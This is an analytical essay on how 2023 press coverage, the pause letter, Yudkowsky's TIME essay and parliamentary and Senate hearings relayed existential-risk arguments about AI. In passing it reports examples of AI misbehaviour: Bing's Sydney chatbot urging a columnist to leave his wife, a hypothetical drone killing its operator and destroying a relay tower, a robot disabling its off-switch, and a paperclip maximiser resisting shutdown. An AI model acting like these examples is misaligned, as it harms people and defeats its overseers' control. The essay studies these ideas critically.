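Press coverage focused on Cohen's answer to question 28. The Independent reported that MPs had heard a warning of human extinction, and illustrated the story with a picture of a protest against killer robots, a different subject. McAdam (2023) wrote in a personal blog post, *The Times Issues Warning on AI*, that such warnings were normal in the tabloids but that finding one in the staid *Times* was "on a whole new level".

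Small differences in the quotation suggest how it spread. In the official transcript, Cohen says "which is that it could kill everyone". The Independent, the *Times* report and Gizmodo's *British doctoral student tells Parliament* replace "that" with dots. Futurism, which credits the *Telegraph*, and The Week's *Call for regulation to stop AI ‘eliminating the whole human race’* have "which is, well, it could kill everyone". Several of these outlets were probably copying one another or an agency. The phrase "eliminating the whole human race" also appears in TRT World's *Researchers warn AI could one day 'kill everyone'* (2023), published the day after the hearing, but neither of the two witnesses uses it in the transcript. The closest match is Osborne's remark about a technology that "perhaps eliminates all human life".

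Cohen's caveats spread less widely. He had told the MPs that the danger came only from algorithms that make long-term plans using a learned model of the world, and that regulators could restrict these and leave most valuable uses of AI alone. He thought superhuman AI was at least several years away, with a small chance that it would arrive within five years and some chance that it would not arrive for sixty. Osborne had said that existing AI was very far from human-level intelligence. He had also compared regulating AI to controlling nuclear weapons, saying only that "perhaps" countries could arrive at similar frameworks, but Gizmodo reported that Cohen wanted AI regulated like nuclear weapons.

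The same hearing also produced different stories. Computer Weekly, a trade magazine, led with Osborne's warning that technology companies were throwing out safeguards to keep up with competitors. Spiked's *AI is not nearly as sophisticated as you think it is* (2023) used the hearing as evidence against the hype, citing Osborne's statement that the best AI programs fail at problems a child can solve and Cohen's admission that he could think of no example of AI replacing people.

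The committee itself used the evidence more calmly. *The governance of artificial intelligence* (2023), an interim report by the House of Commons Science and Technology Committee, lists the existential challenge last of twelve. There the committee quoted Cohen's analogy of a button on Mars that is labelled "geopolitical dominance" but would kill everyone. He said countries would not race to reach the button if they all understood what it did.

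### A chatbot that insulted people

In February, Microsoft let testers try a chatbot in its search engine, Bing. Spiked reported that it gave false answers and insulted users. On 16 February the *New York Times* published a conversation in which the chatbot, whose internal code name was Sydney, told the columnist Kevin Roose that it loved him and that he should leave his wife. Roose had prompted some of the strangest replies by asking about its "shadow self", an idea from the psychologist Carl Jung.

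Readers didn't need Bostrom to find this disturbing, because they had already seen films about machines with disturbing emotions. Sydney did nearly the opposite of Bostrom's treacherous turn, because it behaved badly immediately and in public, and Microsoft responded by limiting the length of conversations. But the episode showed that a large company could release a system without knowing how it would behave, and this 2023 event made a general claim about uncontrollable AI easier to believe.

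### The survey in the *New York Times*

Ezra Klein, who had praised *The Alignment Problem*, wrote a column for the *New York Times* on 12 March called "This Changes Everything". He quoted the AI Impacts survey question on the chance that human inability to control future AI would cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment", and correctly gave the median answer as 10%. He didn't mention the small number of answers or the lower median, 5%, for the broader question. Then he asked whether readers would work on a technology they thought had a 10% chance of wiping out humanity. He had left out disempowerment, so he was counting respondents who feared that people would survive without power as if they had predicted extinction.

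On 24 March the newspaper published an essay by the historian Yuval Noah Harari with Tristan Harris and Aza Raskin, who founded the Center for Humane Technology. The three writers begin by asking whether readers would still board a plane if half the engineers who built it said there was a 10% chance that it would crash and kill everyone on board. They then write that a 2022 survey questioned over 700 top academics and researchers behind the leading AI companies, and that half of them saw at least a 10% chance of extinction or similarly severe disempowerment from future AI systems.

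The essay's claim seems to combine several survey results. "Half" and "over 700" fit the 48% result on long-run impact, but the words about disempowerment come from the two direct questions, which far fewer people answered. The question closest to the essay's wording had a median of 5%, so fewer than half of those who answered it can have said 10% or more. Only the question about loss of control had a median as high as 10%.

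The description of the respondents also exaggerates their standing. AI Impacts had chosen them for their conference papers, whether or not they worked for a leading company. Engineers who assess a plane they have built also know far more about it than researchers know about a machine that nobody has designed. The plane analogy explains well why a 10% risk is large, but it makes the 10% look like the result of an inspection.

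### The pause letter and its twelve works

The Future of Life Institute released the pause letter, *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023), a few days later, on 28 March, though it is dated the 22nd. In the first sentence, the institute claims that "extensive research" has shown that AI with "human-competitive intelligence" can be a grave danger to people and their societies. A note lists the twelve works that make up this research.

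Four are books for general readers: *Superintelligence* (in its 2016 edition), *The Alignment Problem*, *Human Compatible* and *Life 3.0*. The other eight are papers. Besides Cohen's, they include "On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots", in which Emily Bender, Timnit Gebru and two colleagues criticised ever larger language models. Laura Weidinger and colleagues wrote about the harms of such models, while Tyna Eloundou and colleagues wrote about their effect on jobs. Joseph Carlsmith asked whether power-seeking AI is an existential risk, Richard Ngo examined alignment in deep learning, and Dan Hendrycks and Mantas Mazeika proposed ways for AI researchers to analyse existential risks. Benjamin Bucknall and Shiri Dori-Hacohen argued that existing and near-term AI could make other existential risks worse.

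The note cites all twelve works for that one sentence, without identifying a particular passage in any of them. The letter's four best-known questions have no notes, but readers can match them to works on the list by subject.

| The letter asks whether people should | Works in the note on that subject |
|---|---|
| let machines flood information channels with "propaganda and untruth" | Bender and colleagues, Weidinger and colleagues |
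| automate away all the jobs | Eloundou and colleagues |
| develop nonhuman minds that might "outnumber, outsmart, obsolete and replace us" | Bostrom, Tegmark |
| risk "loss of control of our civilization" | Russell, Carlsmith, Cohen and colleagues, Ngo |

These matches are only in topic. The letter contains none of the books' distinctive arguments. It leaves out their paperclip and coffee-robot examples, and their explanations of why a machine would resist correction and why smarter machines might replace people. The words "superintelligence" and "extinction" don't appear in the body of the letter, and "aligned" appears once, in a list of eight qualities that AI systems should have.

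The letter doesn't give a probability either. Its list of sources omits the AI Impacts survey and *The Precipice*, which puts the risk from AI at 1 in 10. The letter cites Carlsmith's paper but leaves out its estimate. Omitting the odds may have been sensible, since people who disagreed about them could still sign.

The letter took its account of the danger from earlier texts, but it relied on material from the previous three months to argue for acting immediately. It cited OpenAI's report on GPT-4 and a paper about early experiments with the model to show that AI was becoming competitive with people at general tasks. It also cited 2023 press interviews with Sam Altman of OpenAI and Demis Hassabis of DeepMind to show that leading companies acknowledged the risks. Some of this newer material therefore came from journalists, who then reported on the letter.

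The books' ideas reached the letter by an unusually clear route. *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (Future of Life Institute, 2023) states that the institute's staff wrote the letter in consultation with experts such as Yoshua Bengio and Russell and with the heads of several non-profits. Tegmark was the institute's president. Two of the four authors were therefore involved with the institute or the drafting, and both signed the letter, so their influence on it did not depend on anyone having read their books.

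### The objection of the Stochastic Parrots authors

On 31 March, Bender, Gebru, Margaret Mitchell and Angelina McMillan-Major answered the letter in a statement from DAIR (2023), the research institute Gebru founded. They agreed with some of its recommendations, including watermarks to distinguish real from synthetic media, which they said they had proposed in 2021. But they thought "fearmongering and AI hype" overshadowed these proposals. Talk of "powerful digital minds", they wrote, inflates what automated systems can do, leads people to trust the output too much and draws attention away from the companies responsible. They wanted regulators to deal with the exploitation of workers, the spread of synthetic media and the concentration of power.

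They also claimed that the letter addressed none of these continuing harms. That is slightly overstated, because the letter asks for watermarking, which is a response to synthetic media, and for liability for harm that AI causes. Their complaint about emphasis is stronger. The letter's main demand was a pause on systems more powerful than GPT-4, which would have done nothing about the systems already in use.

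Reuters' *AI experts disown Musk-backed campaign citing their research* reported that Dori-Hacohen also objected. She told Reuters that AI "does not need to reach human-level intelligence" to worsen risks such as nuclear war and climate change. Hendrycks, another cited researcher, stood by the letter and thought it was sensible to consider unlikely events with devastating consequences.

Tegmark told Reuters that when the institute cites someone, "it just means we claim they're endorsing that sentence", and not that they endorse the letter or that the institute endorses everything they think. The rule is reasonable, but the citation of Stochastic Parrots fits it poorly. The sentence is about systems with human-competitive intelligence, and the paper warns against treating fluent text as a sign of a mind. One could reply that if weaker systems already do harm, stronger ones *can* too, which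 is all the institute claimed in that sentence. Even then, the paper supports the conclusion but not the description of the machines, and its authors objected to the description.

*Superintelligence* fits the sentence imperfectly for the opposite reason, because it is about machines far more intelligent than people. The phrase "extensive research" covers works about systems both well below and far above human ability, and some of their authors thought the others were studying the wrong problem. In its FAQ, the institute replied that present harms and future risks are "not mutually exclusive", but it did not mention the citations.

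### How reporters described the letter

Early stories about the pause letter gave more attention to who had signed it than to the works it cited. One from the IET, a British engineering institution, reported over 1,300 signatures and named Elon Musk, Steve Wozniak, Jaan Tallinn, Emad Mostaque and Andrew Yang. It also named Bengio and Russell, whom it wrongly called DeepMind researchers. TechPlugged's *Tech Leaders and AI Experts Call for Six-Month Pause* introduced Tegmark as an MIT physicist and president of the Future of Life Institute, and mentioned Harari's essay from the week before. Mila's *Yoshua Bengio joins hundreds of signatories in open letter* led with Bengio, who founded Mila.

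The letter's list of signatories encouraged this by describing Russell as co-author of the standard textbook on AI without mentioning *Human Compatible*, and by listing Tegmark without mentioning *Life 3.0*. Journalists also covered the list because some names were false. According to PC Gamer's *That Musk-signed open letter calling for a pause on AI development*, it had at first included Xi Jinping and Meta's chief AI scientist, Yann LeCun, neither of whom had signed. The institute blamed an early leak and tightened its checks.

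The quarrel over the letter's first note drew reporters' attention to it, and the cited work that got the most attention was by researchers who rejected the letter. Reuters mentioned "12 pieces of research", named Stochastic Parrots and described Dori-Hacohen's paper. It named none of the four books, although it quoted Tegmark, who had written one. Fox Business' *Tech experts slam letter calling for AI pause that cited their research* also covered the citations through the researchers' protest. A handful of reports can't show how often newspapers mentioned the books, but the Reuters story shows how a named citation can be lost in news coverage. The letter credited Bostrom, but in the Reuters story his book was only part of the unnamed research.

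### Yudkowsky in *TIME*

On 29 March *TIME* published an essay by Eliezer Yudkowsky, "Pausing AI Developments Isn't Enough. We Need to Shut it All Down". He said he had not signed the letter because it understated the danger and asked for too little. He wrote that if anyone built a superhuman AI under conditions like those of 2023, the most likely result was that literally everyone on Earth would die.

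He argued that nobody knew how to make an AI care about people, and that one that didn't care would neither love nor hate them but could use their atoms for something else. Engineers normally learn from failures, but he thought that here they would have to succeed at the first critical attempt, because a failure would leave nobody to try again. He therefore wanted an indefinite, worldwide halt to large training runs, with no exception for governments or armies, and limits on the computing power that anyone could use. He wrote that countries should be willing to enforce the halt, even by destroying a rogue data centre in an airstrike.

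Much of this predated 2023. The sentence about atoms comes, almost word for word, from a chapter Yudkowsky wrote for *Global Catastrophic Risks*, a 2008 volume that Bostrom co-edited. Yudkowsky had also made the argument about the first attempt at length in a 2022 forum post, "AGI Ruin". If an article from later in 2023 says that people are made of atoms an AI could use, it is probably repeating Yudkowsky, directly or through somebody else, because the wording is distinctive.

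The essay was much easier to quote than the letter's notes. The notes only listed sources, so a reporter would have had to read a book to find a quotation. Yudkowsky wrote under his own name in a famous magazine, predicted that everyone would die, proposed bombing data centres, and disagreed with a letter that was already in the news. The next day a reporter asked about the essay at a White House press briefing. The proposal for airstrikes was the most startling part of the essay and depended most on the rest of the argument, because it sounds deranged without the claim that everyone would otherwise die.

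## 2023 news coverage: what it borrowed and whom it quoted

From April 2023, writers for general newspapers and magazines used many ideas from the books and explainers, usually without naming their sources. The table below lists fourteen articles from large outlets, each chosen because it contains something recognisable from an earlier text. The articles therefore show how writers borrowed and whom they credited, but not how often they borrowed.

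### Paperclips

The *Daily Mail* used the paperclip example on 29 March, the day after the pause letter came out. Horváthová (2025), in *Sci-Fi-Pilled Male Myth-Making*, a London School of Economics dissertation on the British press, notes that the same article also covered lost jobs, privacy, ChatGPT's political leanings and weapons of mass destruction, so it probably gave the example little space.

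Two glossaries gave the paperclip example its own entry. In Billy Perrigo's, for *TIME*, the machine stops people from switching it off because that would mean fewer paperclips, and then uses whatever it can reach to build more factories. Perrigo kept the central reasoning but described the example only as an influential thought experiment, without naming Bostrom. Kif Leswing named Bostrom in a similar glossary for CNBC.

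Cade Metz credited the paperclip example to unnamed experts in a *New York Times* article called "How Could A.I. Destroy Humanity?" He wrote that a machine told to make as many paperclips as possible "could get carried away" and turn everything, including people, into paperclip factories. The factories match Bostrom's 2003 paper better than his book, though Metz may have heard the story from a researcher. The words "carried away" change the example, because Bostrom's machine competently does exactly what its makers told it to do. Metz's wording makes the machine sound faulty, and readers know that engineers can repair faults.

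### "Alignment" and car tyres

The technology investor Ian Hogarth warned *Financial Times* readers in April about a race to build "God-like AI". *Artificial intelligence and existential risk* (Nerlich, 2023), a survey of British press coverage, quotes his explanation of alignment. He described it as research that companies such as OpenAI and DeepMind do to try to reduce existential risk. His example was GPT-4, which researchers had trained to refuse to give advice on self-harm or on getting bigoted language past Twitter's filters. Hogarth therefore used "alignment" to cover both restricting what a chatbot says and protecting human survival, much as Christian had used it for both courtroom software and runaway machines.

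Hogarth also quoted Shane Legg, a co-founder of DeepMind, who had called AI the number one risk of this century in a 2011 interview on LessWrong. *Financial Times* readers therefore saw material from a twelve-year-old forum post presented as a remark by a famous scientist.

Brigitte Nerlich, who studies the language of science, wrote in June that she had known alignment only from car tyres when she started drafting her survey, and now saw it everywhere. She recommended Christian's book to readers who wanted to understand the idea better. That fits the rival account. But the word was not entirely new to the British press. Nerlich found that Stephen Hawking had warned in 2017 of a superintelligent AI whose goals "aren't aligned with ours".

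*The Independent*'s report on the extinction statement, one of the articles Horváthová studied, included a call for AI systems to be "aligned, trustworthy, and loyal". She takes the adjectives as a sign that people talk about AI as if it were human. They are the last three of the eight qualities listed in the pause letter, so the wording came directly from the letter and at most indirectly from the books.

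### Midas, a rhinoceros and a drone

In a *New Yorker* essay comparing AI to the consulting firm McKinsey, the science fiction writer Ted Chiang credited Russell with using the story of King Midas to warn about machines that follow orders too literally. Chiang thought the story's real lesson was that greed destroys people, and he worried about companies using AI to put profit before everything else. The myth supports both readings, but on Chiang's, the trouble would remain even if engineers solved the problem Russell described, because the people giving the orders would still be greedy.

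The coverage also used comparisons with animals other than gorillas. Hinton asked *Guardian* readers to imagine something as far above people in intelligence as people are above frogs. Tegmark used the West African black rhinoceros in an essay for *TIME* and again in the *Guardian*'s "Five ways AI might destroy the world". He argued that people wiped it out because they were more intelligent and had other plans for its horn and habitat, not because they hated it. The rhinoceros is a better comparison than the gorilla because it died out as a side effect of people's other goals, and Bostrom feared the same kind of side effect from a machine whose only goal is to calculate pi.

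In Will Douglas Heaven's article for *MIT Technology Review*, Hinton described a version of instrumental convergence. He said that machines that can set their own sub-goals would try to get more electricity for their chips and make more copies of themselves. Readers would have thought this was Hinton's own idea, although Omohundro and Bostrom had published it years before.

At a conference on air power in London in May, Colonel Tucker Hamilton of the US Air Force described a simulated drone that earned points for destroying missile sites. The drone killed its operator for repeatedly cancelling strikes and, after its trainers taught it not to, destroyed the tower that relayed the operator's orders. News outlets around the world reported this as a test that had taken place. The *Guardian* then reported the Air Force's denial, and Hamilton explained that he had misspoken and was describing a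 thought experiment. The drone behaves like Russell's coffee robot, which disables its off-switch to finish its errand, but there is no evidence that Hamilton got the idea from Russell. Reporters never mistook the paperclip thought experiment for a real event, probably because no company would run such a test, whereas an air force might well test a drone in this way.

### Borrowed figures

Most of the borrowed figures came from the 2022 AI Impacts survey, which some writers reported much better than others. An editorial in *The Economist* on how to worry wisely about AI gave the 48% result alongside the median of 5% and the quarter of respondents who saw no risk, so readers could see that researchers disagreed.

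Perrigo reported in his glossary that 738 researchers, on average, put the chance that people would fail to control advanced AI and die out at 10%. Like Klein in March, he didn't mention that the question also covered disempowerment or that few people had answered it. Tegmark wrote in *TIME* that half of AI researchers gave AI at least a 10% chance of causing human extinction. Harari and his co-authors had made nearly the same mistake in March, but Tegmark had less excuse because he had worked with people in this field for years.

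Some figures in the coverage were new. *Fortune* reported Paul Christiano's podcast estimate of a 10 to 20% chance of an AI takeover in which many or most people die. The figure does not appear in his 2019 essay. In December Kevin Roose wrote a *New York Times* column about "p(doom)", insiders' slang for a person's own probability of an AI catastrophe, and traced the term to LessWrong. Unlike Ord's 1 in 10 estimate, p(doom) has no set definition of catastrophe or time limit, so two people who both answer 10% may be thinking of different events in different centuries.

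| Outlet and writer | Date in 2023 | What the writer used | Kind of use | Who gets the credit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *TIME*, Perrigo | 13 April | paperclips, 10% | uncredited borrowing, borrowed figure | nobody for the paperclips, a 2022 survey for the figure |
| *Financial Times*, Hogarth | 15 April | alignment | uncredited borrowing | researchers at AI companies |
| *The Economist*, editorial | 20 April | 5%, 25% and 48% | borrowed figure | a 2022 survey |
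| *TIME*, Tegmark | 25 April | "half" and 10%, a cleverer species | author as source, borrowed figure | a recent survey |
| *MIT Technology Review*, Heaven | 2 May | convergent sub-goals | uncredited borrowing | Hinton |
| *Fortune* | 3 May | 10 to 20% | author as source | Christiano |
| *The New Yorker*, Chiang | 4 May | King Midas | named citation | Russell |
| *The Guardian*, interview with Hinton | 5 May | a cleverer species | uncredited borrowing | Hinton |
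| CNBC, Leswing | 20 May | paperclips | named citation | Bostrom |
| *The Independent* | 31 May | "aligned" | words from the pause letter | an organisation's call |
| *The Guardian*, on the drone | 2 June | a machine that removes its operator | resemblance only | Hamilton |
| *The New York Times*, Metz | 10 June | paperclips | uncredited borrowing | "experts" |
| *The Guardian*, "Five ways" | 7 July | a cleverer species | author as source | Tegmark |
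| *The New York Times*, Roose | 6 December | p(doom) | named citation | LessWrong |

Even when writers named a source, they credited a person or a forum rather than a book. Chiang mentioned Russell but not *Human Compatible*, and Leswing credited Bostrom with the thought experiment, which predates *Superintelligence*. A search of the 2023 press for the five titles would miss nearly everything in this table.

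### Twenty-two words without a footnote

The extinction statement came from the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit in San Francisco. Its director, Dan Hendrycks, was one of the researchers the pause letter had cited. The statement begins "Mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority" and then names pandemics and nuclear war as comparable risks. It is 22 words long, has no notes and doesn't explain how extinction might happen, so people who disagreed about much else could easily sign it.

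Hinton and Bengio headed the list of signatories. The chief executives of DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic also signed, as did Russell and Tegmark. In its report, *The Independent* cited Demis Hassabis, Sam Altman, Hinton and OpenAI's chief scientist Ilya Sutskever, none of whom had written any of the five books.

One headline was "AI same risk as nuclear wars, experts warn", but signatories to the Center for AI Safety's statement had compared how much attention the risks deserve, not how large they are. The headline also doesn't match the best-known estimate, Toby Ord's, which put the existential risk from AI at a hundred times that from nuclear war.

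The Center's website gave eight examples of how AI could cause a disaster. The BBC reported four, which Nerlich quotes: AI as a weapon, misinformation, power in ever fewer hands, and "enfeeblement", in which people come to depend on machines as in the film *Wall-E*. The other four were systems that pursue a poor stand-in for the real goal, systems that develop goals nobody gave them, deception, and the pursuit of power. These are closest to what Bostrom, Russell and Christiano had written. The BBC's four are easier to picture, and people do most of the harm in them. Its readers therefore got the books' conclusion, that AI could end humanity, without Bostrom and Russell's argument for it.

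### Whom newspapers quoted

Nerlich searched British newspapers for articles that contain both "existential risk" and a term for AI, and found about 200 between 2007 and June 2023. Bostrom appears in the first, about a television series, and in the coverage from then on. Martin Rees, the Astronomer Royal, became prominent in 2012, when he and others founded a centre for the study of existential risk at Cambridge. Musk's name appears more often from 2015, and in 2023 the important newcomers are Hinton and Altman. Nerlich surveyed the articles for a blog post and did not count quotations. Her search would also have missed any article that warned of extinction without using the phrase "existential risk".

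The German study *Who dominates the discourse on ChatGPT?*, by Lüders, Promies and colleagues, examined 905 articles about text-generating AI published in ten newspapers and magazines between November 2022 and April 2024. It counted 1,247 cases of someone being quoted on the subject. People from companies accounted for 30.07% of these, scientists for 29.83% and politicians for 11.95%. Musk appeared 33 times and Altman 32, together only about 5% of the total, but most people in the sample appeared just once.

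Both men had publicly recommended *Superintelligence* in 2014 or 2015. A reporter who quoted either of them on the dangers of AI may have unknowingly repeated ideas from Bostrom's book, and a search for Bostrom's name would not find this. The German figures don't measure how often it happened, because Lüders and colleagues counted anything a person said about these systems, including remarks about products.

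Lüders and colleagues also sorted the speakers they considered experts by what each contributed. About 41% developed AI, 25% offered moral judgements, and only 20% explained or studied how the technology works. The moral group includes the novelist John Grisham three times. In the first months, newspapers mostly quoted people who used chatbots or were affected by them, but in April 2023 developers and moral commentators overtook them. Lüders and colleagues think the pause letter may have caused this change, but it did not last and they could not test the explanation.

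Journalists also sometimes asked authors about topics that had little to do with their books. In July the *Guardian* reported Russell's view that AI would probably end the traditional classroom.

### What changed Hinton's mind, and Bengio's

Hinton left Google in the spring and told the *New York Times* why in an article published on 1 May. He had thought machines smarter than people were 30 to 50 years away or more, but he no longer thought so.

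To explain the change, he told *MIT Technology Review* that a human brain has about 100 trillion connections and the largest language models had a trillion at most, yet GPT-4 knew hundreds of times more than any one person. He reasoned that if a network can hold more knowledge in a hundredth of the connections, it may have a better way of learning than the brain does. He also told the BBC that many copies of one model can each study different material and then combine the changes to their connections, so that every copy knows what any of them has learned, whereas people have to pass on knowledge slowly, in words. *Wired* reported that he was also impressed when Google's PaLM model explained why a joke was funny.

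All of these reasons are about machines, not books, and they mainly concern when machines might overtake people. Hinton had doubted for years that people could control machines more intelligent than themselves. In Khatchadourian's 2015 profile of Bostrom, Hinton remarks that less intelligent things have no good record of controlling more intelligent ones, and says he does not expect machines to overtake people before 2070. In May 2023 he told CNN almost the same thing about control, though his estimate of the date had changed.

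Bengio gave a similar reason in an April blog post about the pause letter. He wrote, "I probably would not have signed such a letter a year ago", and attributed his change of opinion to unexpectedly fast progress. In 2015 he had been sceptical of a rapid intelligence explosion. In May he published a longer post on how "rogue AIs" might arise, which covers instrumental goals and machines that seize control of their own rewards. In it he compares such machines to corporations, as Russell had done in the Reith Lectures.

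In these accounts, neither Hinton nor Bengio credits a book with changing his mind, which is good evidence for the rival explanation of what set off the warnings of 2023. But when they had to explain why smarter machines would be dangerous, both men used arguments that Bostrom, Russell and others had set out long before. Both had known those arguments for at least eight years but had thought there was plenty of time.

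### Bostrom's old email

On 9 January 2023 Bostrom published an apology for an email he had sent to a mailing list in the mid-1990s. In the email he claimed that Black people are less intelligent than white people, and used a racial slur. He had heard that somebody was searching the list's archives and decided to publish the email himself. He called it disgusting and repudiated it. Many critics found the apology evasive, partly because he did not reject outright the idea that groups differ genetically in intelligence and said only that he was no expert on the question. Oxford University condemned the views in the email and opened an investigation. According to a statement on Bostrom's website, the investigators told him in August that they did not consider him a racist and thought his apology was sincere.

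The press still covered Bostrom. The *New York Times* interviewed him in April, although about whether AI systems might be sentient, and CNBC credited him in May. But he appeared less than one might expect, given that he wrote the best-known book on the subject. The email may be one reason. Another is that editors could now call Hinton, who had helped to invent the technology and had just left Google. Perrigo and Metz both told the paperclip story without naming Bostrom. They may have been avoiding his name, or they may have written "experts" to save space. None of the media studies compares how often newspapers quoted him before and after January 2023. Even a fall in his share of quotations would be hard to interpret, since so many new people were talking about AI.

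### How much of the coverage was about extinction

All five books had been published by the end of 2020. Vicsek, Feher and Nguyen (2026), in *Disappointment or hype?*, studied the 208 articles centred on AI that the *New York Times*, the *Washington Post* and the *Wall Street Journal* published between July 2021 and June 2022. Only a few mentioned a threat to humanity's existence. The word "superintelligence" hardly appeared, and writers who used it or "artificial general intelligence" were usually complaining about hype. More than half of the articles discussed what AI still could not do. The three newspapers had had years to take up the books' warning and had mostly ignored it, which is strong evidence that the books alone could not make extinction front-page news.

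*How ChatGPT Changed the Media's Narratives on AI* found that, in its sample of popular English-language news sites, the monthly number of articles on AI rose from 132 before ChatGPT's release to 842 after it. The articles came from Google searches, which may favour recent pages. The share with at least one expression of danger rose modestly, from 37.7% to 44.8%, but with the higher volume, the number of such articles went from roughly 50 a month to 377. The relative frequency of forms of the word "warn" tripled.

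For that analysis, two people also read 400 sentences about danger, half from before ChatGPT and half from after. AI was the source of the danger in about a third of the earlier sentences and about two-thirds of the later ones. Much of the increase came from fraud, cheating and other misuse, while broad or unspecified threats roughly doubled, to just under a third of the sentences. Extinction would fall in that last group, along with a good deal of general unease.

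The best figure for existential risk itself comes from Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos (2025), in *Global Perspectives of AI Risks and Harms*. They gathered 42,853 English-language articles from 27 countries, published between January 2022 and October 2024, and used the language model GPT-4o to pick out the 16,312 that reported harm from AI.

| Risk | Share of the 16,312 articles |
|---|---|
| Societal, such as lost jobs and political deception | 50.6% |
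| Legal and rights-related, such as privacy and bias | 32.9% |
| Cognitive, such as over-reliance on AI | 14.2% |
| Content safety, such as abusive images | 8.29% |
| Existential | 7.24% |
| Environmental | 1.86% |

An article can appear in several rows. The existential share is about 1,180 articles, or less than 3% of everything collected. This share was highest in Europe and the Middle East, at about 9%, and lowest in Africa. Right-leaning outlets reported existential risks more often than left-leaning ones, 9.1% compared with 6.8%.

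The 7.24% figure is imprecise for several reasons. Allaham and colleagues could download only about a quarter of the articles they had selected, largely because of paywalls, so paywalled newspapers are probably under-represented. Their existential category includes wars that follow from a loss of control, as well as human extinction. GPT-4o put about 15% of a test sample into plainly wrong categories. The figure is also an average over 34 months, so it doesn't show peaks. In Horváthová's British sample from the six months after ChatGPT's release, the number of articles on AI as an existential risk peaked in May 2023.

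Horváthová's database search produced 423 articles, of which 196, from 33 newspapers, dealt with the subject. Most of them mentioned it only in passing. She analysed five closely and found that even these spent little space on how a catastrophe would happen. Typically the writer quoted an influential person on the danger, then moved on to jobs, China or disinformation. Five articles is a very small sample, and she chose them to cover a range of themes, but her finding is consistent with how the BBC treated the Center for AI Safety's list.

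According to the University of Manchester's *Less hype, more drama*, João Magalhães and Rik Smit examined how the *New York Times*, the Dutch *de Volkskrant* and the Brazilian *Folha de S.Paulo* covered AI from June 2020 to September 2023. Writers in all three compared AI to nuclear weapons or climate change. They also tended to treat AI as inevitable, with only its direction still open. Magalhães thought this served the large technology companies, because it left little room for people who wanted to refuse the technology. The same criticism could apply to Bostrom and Russell, who both put far more effort into making advanced AI safe than into asking whether anyone should build it.

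These researchers counted speakers, tones, kinds of risk and turns of phrase, but none of them set out to count citations of books. Lüders and colleagues recorded the name of every person quoted, so someone could search their data for Bostrom, Russell and Tegmark, but that search would miss the paperclip example that Metz attributed to unnamed "experts".

### Did reporters relay one community's account?

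Nirit Weiss-Blatt, an independent researcher, calls the 2023 coverage an "AI panic". According to Nielsen's summary of her work in *How news coverage, often uncritical, helps build up the AI hype*, some journalists emphasised claims about future extinction and so drew attention away from discrimination, inequality and the environmental cost of AI. Others have added that these claims came largely from one network of people, and that reporters did not say so.

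There was certainly a network, and many people in it were effective altruists or belonged to the circle around Yudkowsky's writings. Open Philanthropy, which Karnofsky co-founded, gave the Center for AI Safety about $5 million in 2022. Horváthová found that all five articles she examined mentioned people or institutions with ties to effective altruism, but none mentioned effective altruism itself.

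Her evidence is weaker than it sounds. She writes that Bostrom founded the Future of Life Institute, but he directed the similarly named Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford. She also counts Altman as a prominent effective altruist, which is doubtful. She says openly that she is on the political left and opposes the focus on distant AI risks. Still, reporters who quoted the Center for AI Safety could have added half a sentence about its funding, as they do with think tanks that take money from oil companies.

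Nielsen, who directed the Reuters Institute for the Study of Journalism at Oxford, thinks industry's influence on coverage is the larger problem. In a study of British coverage in 2018, his colleagues found that nearly 60% of articles were tied to industry products, initiatives or announcements, and that a third of the sources came from industry. A review of 30 studies found mostly positive coverage with an economic slant. Nearly all of this research predates ChatGPT, as Nielsen acknowledges, so it can't refute a charge about 2023. The 7.24% figure is better evidence against the idea that extinction crowded out everything else, since articles on societal risks were seven times as common. The complaint about disclosure could still be fair even if only a hundred articles had mentioned extinction.

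Some reporters disclosed the connection. Metz, in the article with the paperclips, wrote that Yudkowsky's online posts had created a community of believers that had become influential in universities, think tanks and the technology industry. He added that the organisations behind both open letters had close ties to this community. In July, Nitasha Tiku reported in the *Washington Post* that money from effective altruists was drawing students at elite universities into work on AI risk.

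The charge also fits Hinton and Bengio poorly, because they had made their careers outside the network, and Hinton gave his own reasons for changing his mind. Most of the researchers who answered the AI Impacts survey were also from outside the network, although Grace and her colleagues wrote the questions.

The charge is strongest for the last two weeks of March, before Hinton had spoken out. In those weeks Harari's essay cited the survey's 10%, Tegmark's institute published the pause letter, and *TIME* ran Yudkowsky's essay. AI Impacts, which ran the survey, had started out at Yudkowsky's institute with an early grant from Tegmark's, but a newspaper reader could have taken the three for separate warnings.

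## 2023 in Washington: hearings, testimony and White House questions

On 16 May 2023 a US Senate Judiciary subcommittee questioned Sam Altman of OpenAI, Christina Montgomery of IBM and Gary Marcus, an emeritus professor of psychology and a critic of the AI of the day. The chairman, Richard Blumenthal, began by playing an introduction that ChatGPT had written and AI software had voiced, using a clone of his voice made from his speeches. The transcript is in the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Oversight of A.I.: Rules for Artificial Intelligence* (2024).

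### A sentence from 2015

When Blumenthal turned to jobs, he quoted Altman's earlier written claim that building machines more intelligent than people is "probably the greatest threat to the continued existence of humanity". He suggested that Altman "may have had in mind the effect on jobs", which was Blumenthal's own biggest nightmare.

The sentence comes from Altman's *Machine intelligence, part 1* (2015), a blog post written before OpenAI existed, which doesn't mention employment. Altman compares the threat with an engineered virus, which he considers more certain to happen but unlikely to kill every human in the universe. He writes that a machine need not be evil to kill everyone. It might simply not care about people and wipe them out while pursuing some other goal, since the resources people use would be useful for most goals. He compares this to the way people kill bacteria when they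 wash their hands, without wishing them any ill.

In the next paragraph, Altman recommends Bostrom's "excellent book" *Superintelligence* as the best thing he had seen on the topic. His post has much in common with the book. He argues that survival would be a useful subgoal for many programs even if nobody had told them to survive, which is part of instrumental convergence, and that progress might look slow and then suddenly "go vertical".

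But Altman doesn't say he learned any of this from Bostrom, and some of the post has other origins. He recalls from studying in Stanford's AI lab that programs often reach their targets in ways nobody predicted. He also describes machines replacing humans as evolution working as designed, though he feels people should fight it anyway. The post is therefore good evidence that Altman knew and admired the book, but weaker evidence of where he got each idea.

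Olivia Jimenez copied both parts of Altman's post onto the forum LessWrong on 28 April 2023, 18 days before he testified, under the title *Sam Altman's 2015 Blog Posts Machine Intelligence Parts 1 & 2*. She was surprised that more people hadn't read them. Nothing shows that Blumenthal's staff found the sentence there. Blumenthal didn't give the sentence's date or source, so people watching could not have known that it was eight years old or that Altman had gone on to recommend Bostrom.

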